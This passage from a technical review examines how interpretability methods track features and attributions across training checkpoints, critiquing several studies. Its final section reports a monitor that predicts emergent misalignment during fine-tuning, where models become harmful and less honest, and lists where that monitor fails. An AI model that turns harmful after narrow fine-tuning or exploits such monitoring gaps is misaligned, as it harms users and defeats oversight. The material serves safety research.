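where u_i is d_i scaled to length 1 and the sum includes i itself. Two perpendicular features have a dimensionality of 1 each. Two identical ones have ½ each, because they share a single direction. The total first fell and then rose, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues think that the model compresses its initialisation features to make room for new ones.

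The timing fits their account, but learning "statistics" and learning "features" aren't clearly separate. Features present at initialisation respond mainly to individual tokens, and predicting the next token from the current one requires little more than that. The early stage could therefore consist of learning to use features that random weights already provide.

### When the output weights are still learning

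Measuring a feature by its effect on the output has a further complication early in training. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation vector h by a row of weights for that token, w. These rows form the *readout*, which also changes during training. The change in a token's score between two checkpoints is

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

A better score can therefore come from better activations, a better readout or both.

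*Learning to Read Out* applies a crosscoder to the readout weights. Each input is one token's row, followed over 32 checkpoints, so the method needs no text. In three Pythia models, the readout changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest change came at 1% to 3%, but it could have been due to chance (p = 0.12).

The readout of the fully trained Pythia-160M groups words by meaning, so a probe can recognise categories such as animals. By step 1,000, probes could recognise all 35 categories tested. Because the probes work directly on the weights, their results are independent evidence for an early reorganisation.

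Activations can contain information that the readout cannot yet use. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a probe classified the subjects of sentences as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step, so Bayazit and colleagues' checkpoint at 1 billion tokens is from about step 500, at the beginning of this reorganisation. If a feature has a small indirect effect at that checkpoint, the model may not represent the pattern yet, or it may represent the pattern but be unable to use it for the output.

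An experiment with small models supports a causal role for the readout. Raising only the readout's learning rate from a quarter of normal to four times normal moved the median feature's peak from step 128 to step 32. The gap between the information in the activations and the model's predictions also closed sooner, and the final error hardly changed. The experiment had only one run per setting, and the readout held 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

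The choice of checkpoints strongly affects these histories too. In Pythia-1B, 24% of readout features peaked early and then decayed. Leaving out the checkpoints before step 256 reduced that share to 0.02%.

### Does a shared code follow one feature?

A crosscoder represents each feature with the same activations at every checkpoint, so a feature's direction can change during training but the inputs it responds to can't. Xu and colleagues followed a "firm" feature that narrowed from two senses of the word to companies, a change that a crosscoder can't represent within one feature. It might instead learn one feature for the company sense, present throughout, and another for "hold firm" that disappears, so the narrowing would look like the loss of a feature.

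Ge and colleagues' crosscoders relax this rule slightly. A feature counts as active at a checkpoint only if its activation times its decoder norm there exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a norm of 0.25 requires an activation above 2, while a norm of 1 requires one above only 0.5. A feature can therefore respond to more inputs as its decoder norm grows, but it can't swap one set of inputs for another.

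Ge and colleagues found that, in rare cases, one pattern had several successive features. Three features in Pythia-160M responded to long passages of repeated text, each during a separate part of training. After step 2,000, almost exactly one feature for this pattern was present at any checkpoint, but larger dictionaries divided the pattern's history among more features. Reading each feature's curve separately would suggest that the network repeatedly lost one feature and formed another. Ge and colleagues searched for features with similar decoder directions at different checkpoints, which can reveal such a chain.

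A shared code can also make a feature seem to exist before the network has learned it. The encoder combines activations from all checkpoints, so the finished model's activations can determine when a feature is active. Suppose a feature responds to "firm" only in the company sense. The untrained network can't distinguish the senses, but its activations still encode the word "firm". The decoder for that checkpoint may use the feature to help reconstruct the word, which would give the feature a positive decoder norm from the start.

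Ge and colleagues argue that wrongly combined features would be hard to interpret, and they see no sign of this. But people interpret a feature from its shared activations, which could look coherent in this example. The probes are a better test, because a probe on the untrained network would fail to separate the two senses of "firm", showing that the feature for companies had not yet formed.

### Features that only look new

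The L1 sparsity penalty in the equation above can make a feature appear specific to one checkpoint when it isn't. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a weak feature altogether. If a feature really contributes a vector of length a, the crosscoder chooses the length u that minimises (a − u)² + λu, which is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The table shows the result for λ = 2, together with two alternatives to the L1 penalty:

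| Method | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 0.8 | 3 |
| L1 penalty | 0 | 2 |
| Tanh penalty | 0 | 2.99 |
| BatchTopK, if it selects the feature | 0.8 | 3 |

With an L1 penalty, the feature seems absent at the earlier checkpoint, although it already has more than a quarter of its later strength.

The tanh penalty replaces λu with λ tanh(u), which levels off for large contributions. Ge and colleagues and *Learning to Read Out* use penalties of this kind. These penalties largely avoid shrinking strong features but can still erase weak ones, so a feature may appear to emerge later and more abruptly than it did. BatchTopK has no penalty on the norms. It keeps the strongest features, a fixed number per input on average, and sets the rest to zero.

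In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents a shared pattern with different features at different checkpoints. The L1 penalty does not discourage this. Across two checkpoints, one feature with norms of 1 and 1 has the same penalty as two features that are active on the same inputs, one with norms of 1 and 0 and the other with norms of 0 and 1. BatchTopK favors the shared feature because it limits the number of active features, and the separate features count as two instead of one.

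Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by comparing Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version. Their L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. They checked these features with *latent scaling*, which finds the multiple β of a feature's contribution that best fits each model's activations. If β is 0.6 for the original model and 1 for the chat model, the ratio is 0.6, so the feature isn't new. They calculated these ratios separately for the reconstruction and the remaining error to distinguish decoupling from shrinkage. Most of the 3,176 features failed the test, while most of the chat-only features from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

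An intervention gave the same result. The researchers added groups of features to the original model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the features that looked most chat-specific by their norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, adding the features that looked most chat-specific worked no better than adding the others.

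This matters for the agreement results because Bayazit and colleagues' annotated features come from L1 crosscoders. In OLMo, for example, one detector for regular plural nouns has all its RelIE at 4 billion tokens, and another has all of it at 33 billion. OLMo may have replaced one detector with the other, or the crosscoder may have divided a single pattern between them. Ablation can't show which happened, because if the crosscoder has shrunk a feature's decoder norm to zero at a checkpoint, removing the feature there changes nothing and its indirect effect is also zero.

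Training the same crosscoders with BatchTopK would be a good check. Latent scaling is harder to apply to pretraining because it tests for a feature along the direction that feature has in one of the two models. Fine-tuning may leave most directions nearly unchanged, but pretraining rotates them, so a rotated feature could look absent. Fitting a new direction at each checkpoint, as Ge and colleagues do with their probes, would avoid this problem.

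Both remedies still assume a shared code. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different inputs.

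## Fine-tuning: when a classifier's evidence settles and when it moves to a shortcut

Crosscoders follow patterns inside a model. A method that needs less computation is to run an attribution at every checkpoint and record which parts of the input get credit for the output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did this for networks learning Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They trained six networks, saved each one 200 times, and ran every saved copy on the same frames from a game played by a fully trained network.

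Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the network's output among the pixels. For each object, they compared its share of this relevance with its share of the frame:

r = (relevance on the object / total relevance) × (area of the frame / area of the object).

If the ball covers 1% of the frame and gets 10% of the relevance, r is 10. Relevance grew first on the ball and a few epochs later on the paddle. From about epoch 50, it also grew on the tunnels that good players dig at the sides of the wall to get the ball behind it. The networks began to dig tunnels after roughly 40 epochs, which supports this account.

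The researchers then repeated the measurement with gradient maps, which show where a small change to the picture would alter the output most. These maps gave no weight to the tunnels in any of the six networks. Whether a given training run seems to contain a change of strategy can therefore depend on the attribution method.

### Drift in the importance of words

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on narrower data. The preprint *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) uses attributions to study when a text classifier's evidence settles during fine-tuning.

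At each epoch, Dhayalkar computes an attribution E_j for every token j of a text. It multiplies the vector that represents the token by the gradient of the score for the correct label. Each attribution then becomes a share of the total:

e_j = |E_j| / (Σ_k |E_k| + ε),

where ε is again a tiny constant. The *drift* of a text is one minus the Spearman rank correlation between its shares at two successive epochs. Here is an invented example for the text "dull but moving film", with the correct label "positive":

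| Word | Attribution at epoch 2 | Share | Attribution at epoch 3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving | 0.50 | 50% | 0.35 | 35% |
| dull | −0.30 | 30% | −0.45 | 45% |
| film | 0.15 | 15% | 0.15 | 15% |
| but | 0.05 | 5% | 0.05 | 5% |

"Moving" and "dull" swap ranks, which lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8, so the drift is 0.2. Averaging the drift over a fixed set of texts, the probe set, gives one value D_t per epoch.

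Drift doesn't depend on the sign of an attribution. If the attribution of "dull" changed from −0.45 to +0.45, the drift would be zero, although the word would now support "positive" instead of opposing it. We therefore can't use low drift to identify trusted evidence.

Ranks also don't show how much a word matters. If "film" and "but" swapped places, the drift would again be 0.2, although neither word has much influence. If the share of "moving" grew from 50% to 90% and the other shares shrank in proportion, the drift would be zero, although the model would now depend almost entirely on one word.

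### Why the stabilization point was always epoch 3

The *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (RSP) is the first epoch at which drift, averaged over a short window, is no higher than a threshold τ:

RSP = the smallest t for which (D_t + … + D_{t+w−1}) / w ≤ τ.

Dhayalkar used a window of w = 2 epochs and set τ to each run's median drift value. Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs on each of two tasks. In SST-2, the model judges whether a passage from a film review is positive or negative. In QNLI, it judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Each model-task pair had three runs with different random seeds, and the probe set consisted of 500 validation examples.

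The RSP was 3 in every run. Dhayalkar interprets this as evidence that attributions settle early in training, by the time accuracy levels off or before. But the definition of the RSP makes a value of 3 almost inevitable. Five epochs give only four drift values, because the first epoch has no earlier one to compare with. If the values at epochs 2 to 5 are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their median is (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25.

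| Window | Average drift | At or below 0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs 2 and 3 | 0.40 | No |
| Epochs 3 and 4 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Epochs 4 and 5 | 0.15 | Yes |

The RSP is 3, and it would be 3 for any other four steadily falling values. Their median is the average of the middle two, which are the values for epochs 3 and 4, so the window covering those epochs always meets the threshold exactly. The window before it always fails because it contains the largest value.

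The RSP can be 3 even if drift doesn't keep falling. With values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, the median is 0.175, and the first two windows average 0.3 and 0.125. The RSP is again 3, although drift has been rising since that epoch. If the first value is large enough, the RSP is 3 whatever the order of the other values.

The RSP also depends on how long training lasts. If drift fell steadily over 21 epochs, the RSP would be 11, because the threshold is the median drift, which always falls in the middle of such a run. The size of the drift doesn't affect the RSP, since dividing every value by 100 would divide the threshold by 100 too. The RSP could differ between models if the threshold were chosen in advance and the runs were longer.

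The drift curves don't depend on this rule. They fell early in training and then stayed low, so the ranking of words by importance changed less from one epoch to the next. Small changes can still add up over many epochs. Comparing each epoch with the final one as well as with the previous one would show whether the attributions had settled or were still moving slowly in one direction.

### A planted token

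In a second experiment, Dhayalkar created a shortcut by putting a special token at the start of 80% of the training examples. One token marked one label, and a second token marked the other. The validation texts contained neither. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the ordinary runs and for those with planted tokens:

| Model and task | Ordinary, epoch 3 | Ordinary, peak | Planted, epoch 3 | Planted, peak |
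|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 90.2 | 91.2 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.1 | 88.9 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 91.4 | 92.1 | 89.7 | 90.6 |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.2 | 91.4 | 88.6 | 88.8 |

A model that used only the tokens, and guessed when an example had none, would be right on about 90% of the training examples but only about half of the validation examples. The fine-tuned models did far better than that on validation, so they had also learned to use the text. Their peak accuracy was still 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points lower than in the ordinary runs, which had no planted tokens. Accuracy therefore showed some sign of the shortcut, but only when compared with an ordinary run.

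Dhayalkar measured drift on validation texts, which never contain the planted tokens, so drift can't show this shortcut directly. The evidence comes from a separate measurement on 200 training examples that contain a planted token. In the one seed plotted, the token's share of the attribution rose to a peak near epoch 3, while validation accuracy remained high.

This is useful evidence that the models responded to the token, but a growing share of attribution doesn't prove that they relied on it more. If the token's attribution stays at 0.4 while that of the rest of the text falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the token's share rises from 40% to 67%. A more direct test would be to add the wrong token to validation texts at every epoch and count how many predictions change.

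The measurement also requires knowing which token to watch, but real shortcuts, such as the people in ImageNet's pictures of bow ties, aren't marked.

A similar experiment with pictures shows why the choice of probe set matters. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, added a red square to training pictures of sheep and fine-tuned a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep. It couldn't highlight the cause of the error, the missing square, because it only maps what is in the test picture.

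Bacha and George instead looked for the cause in the training pictures. They found the ones whose effect on the network's weights was most closely related to that of the test picture, then computed which of their pixels mattered most to this relation. The resulting map highlighted the red square.

In another experiment, researchers trained 17 small networks, adding a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog pictures in the training data. As the patch became more common, the networks more often mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the most important training pixels lay inside the patch. The experiment compared different networks rather than checkpoints of one network, but researchers could map the important pixels at each checkpoint to see when a network starts relying on a shortcut.

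### Can attributions track growing reliance?

To test an attribution method over training, researchers need a network whose reliance on a cue is certain to grow. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) set up these conditions in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* using photographs of similar bird species. They assigned the labels "positive" and "negative" at random, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered only the positive pictures, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or changing the brightness.

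A network can reliably do better than 50% on such pictures only by using the alteration. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 95% during training, its reliance on the alteration must have risen too. Rising accuracy doesn't show this for Dhayalkar's planted token, because a model can reach high accuracy from the rest of the text.

Zhou and colleagues tested five attribution methods on five kinds of alteration. They measured what share of the total attribution fell on the altered region as accuracy rose. The share increased clearly and consistently only for watermarks, and only with SHAP, which hides different combinations of parts of a picture to estimate how much each part contributes. The other trends were weak or noisy.

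Even in networks with over 95% accuracy, no method consistently placed nearly all its attribution on the altered region. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution there on average when the region covered 40% of the picture. A random map would have placed 40%.

Grad-CAM was one of the five methods, so these results also apply to I2X: the network's reliance on a prototype may be growing even if the prototype's Grad-CAM intensity stays flat. We can't tell from the study how often this happens with digits or animals, where the evidence is part of the object rather than an added artefact.

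Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run in which researchers train a network that must use a known cue, then check whether the planned method finds that cue. For research on checkpoints, the dry run should cover the whole of training, because a method that finds a watermark in the finished network may still misidentify when the network began to use it.

More recent tests with known cues give mixed results. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained separate classifiers with a coloured block added to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures, using a different colour for each class. Scores from the paper's own concept-based method tracked the classifiers' reliance on the block, with correlations of 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. None of the three versions of an older concept-based method tracked it reliably on both datasets.

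Their measure of reliance is the difference between accuracy on clean pictures and accuracy on a set of pictures in which the block appears at the rate used in training. This difference depends on the rate as well as on the classifier. Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of pictures without the block and all pictures with it. If 20% of the validation pictures contain the block, its accuracy is 76%, a difference of 6 points. If all of them contain it, the difference is 30 points, even though the classifier is the same. Some of the high correlation may therefore reflect the rate rather than a change in reliance. Dividing the difference by the rate would correct for this.

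Attention weights are another common measure of how strongly a model draws on each word, but they did poorly in a text experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Beer reviews were labeled at random, and only the articles indicated the label, with "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The classifier was right over 97% of the time, yet only 8.6% of its attention fell on the articles, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

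Attention was more informative in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which studies language models that follow a cue pointing to one answer of a multiple-choice question. The researchers examined attention heads, the components that move information between words. At each of 15 checkpoints from five models, they chose the head that attended most to the cue. Its attention to the suggested answer had a correlation of 0.96 with how often the model followed the cue.

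When they chose the head once, in the pretrained model, and followed it across ten checkpoints, the correlation was −0.47, which could easily be due to chance with only ten points. The head at that index no longer carried the signal, as can happen when a neuron starts responding to something new. But the correlation of 0.96 came mostly from differences between pretrained and fine-tuned models, so it is weak evidence that attention can track gradual changes within one run.

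An attribution history is hard to check without a known cue. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) follows attributions in Olmo-3-7B-Think, a language model, through twelve checkpoints of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In cases where an early checkpoint had failed to follow instructions, attribution shifted towards the task and away from the answer written so far. This shift plausibly explains how the model improved, but the researchers selected these cases because the early checkpoint failed on them, so we would expect some improvement at later checkpoints anyway.

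### Following traits to predict harmful behaviour

A monitor is easier to evaluate if it predicts something researchers can measure separately at each checkpoint. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to predict *emergent misalignment*, which occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

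They followed seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they asked the original model the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite. They used the difference between the average activations in the two cases, scaled to length 1, as the trait's direction. Like I2X, this method fixes the vocabulary at one checkpoint, but it uses the first checkpoint instead of the last.

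Every ten training steps, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations. For each trait t, they then computed

Δs_t = (h_now − h_start) · d_t,

where h_now and h_start are the average activations at the current checkpoint and before fine-tuning, and d_t is the trait's direction. For example, if the average activation moves by (2, −1) and the direction for harmlessness is (−0.6, 0.8), the change is 2 × (−0.6) + (−1) × 0.8 = −2. The model has moved away from harmlessness by this measure.

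A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses the seven changes to predict what share of the model's answers to 72 open-ended questions would be harmful. The researchers measured the actual share by having GPT-4o rate the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the ratable answers were harmful.

They fitted a separate monitor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using fine-tuning runs on four datasets, and tested it on three others. The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 runs, 217 of them dangerous. The table compares the monitor with several alternatives, including SAE features:

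| Input and prediction method | Dangerous checkpoints missed (of 217) | False alarms (of 251) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 4 | 5 | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, ridge regression | 36 | 53 | 0.936 |
| SAE features, random forest | 87 | 5 | 0.963 |
| SAE features, gradient boosting | 91 | 5 | 0.975 |
| SAE features, ridge regression | 69 | 50 | 0.873 |
| Size of the activation change, random forest | 52 | 5 | 0.959 |
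| Training loss, random forest | 102 | 40 | 0.763 |

The traits did best, but their advantage over the SAE features is smaller than it looks from the number of missed checkpoints. With gradient boosting, the SAE version had an AUC of 0.975, close to the 0.989 of the traits with a random forest. It missed many checkpoints mainly because its predictions were too low for the 6% threshold. Adjusting the threshold on the calibration data might remove much of the gap.

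The SAE may also have been at a disadvantage. Nghiem and colleagues trained it on the original model's activations but describe using it to encode the average *change* in activations, which it wasn't trained to represent. A fairer test would encode each prompt's activations at both checkpoints and then compare the features, though the dictionary could still fit the activations less well as fine-tuning continued.

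The choice of traits seems to matter. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints with a random forest, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

### How far the monitor can be trusted

The test datasets resembled one of the calibration datasets. All the dangerous test runs used risky financial advice or misleading professional advice, and the calibration data included bad medical advice. When the researchers calibrated the monitors without the medical dataset and then tested them on it, the monitors missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

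For Qwen and Gemma, this failure occurred because removing the medical data left no dangerous checkpoints for calibration. A random forest averages values from the examples it was fitted on, so it can't predict a share above 6% if every example is below 6%. When Nghiem and colleagues added runs on reckless advice about extreme sports and left out all the other advice datasets, the monitors missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. The monitors can therefore detect some new kinds of harmful training, but only after calibration on enough dangerous examples.

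As a control for the extreme-sports data, the researchers paired each reckless answer with a harmless answer to the same prompt and fine-tuned separate copies of the models on each set. Copies trained on the reckless answers gave harmful responses 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for those trained on the harmless answers. In Llama, harmless fine-tuning moved the traits 72% as far as reckless fine-tuning did, but the predicted share of harmful answers was only 21% as high, so the monitor's prediction depends on more than how far the traits moved.

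The monitor gave little advance warning. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen and afterwards in four. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. The monitor's practical benefit is that it can reduce testing by showing when a full behavioural test is worth running.

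Changing the training set-up can make the monitor much less reliable. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. When the researchers updated all the weights, the same monitors missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a random forest fitted to the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and recalibration on the larger model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were misaligned before fine-tuning began, and recalibration did not fix this.

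The traits describe a model's general disposition, not its evidence for a particular answer. All the measurements come from neutral prompts, so they can't show which words in a question led to a harmful reply. A trait's name also isn't enough to diagnose what changed, because one direction can reflect a much broader change. For example, a monitor that used only the honesty direction missed just 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints.

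Nghiem and colleagues also point out that the monitor doesn't identify what causes the misalignment. To test whether harmful answers depend on these directions, researchers could undo the change along them at a dangerous checkpoint and ask the model the 72 questions again. Repeating the test with an equally large change along random directions would show how much of any improvement was specific to the traits.
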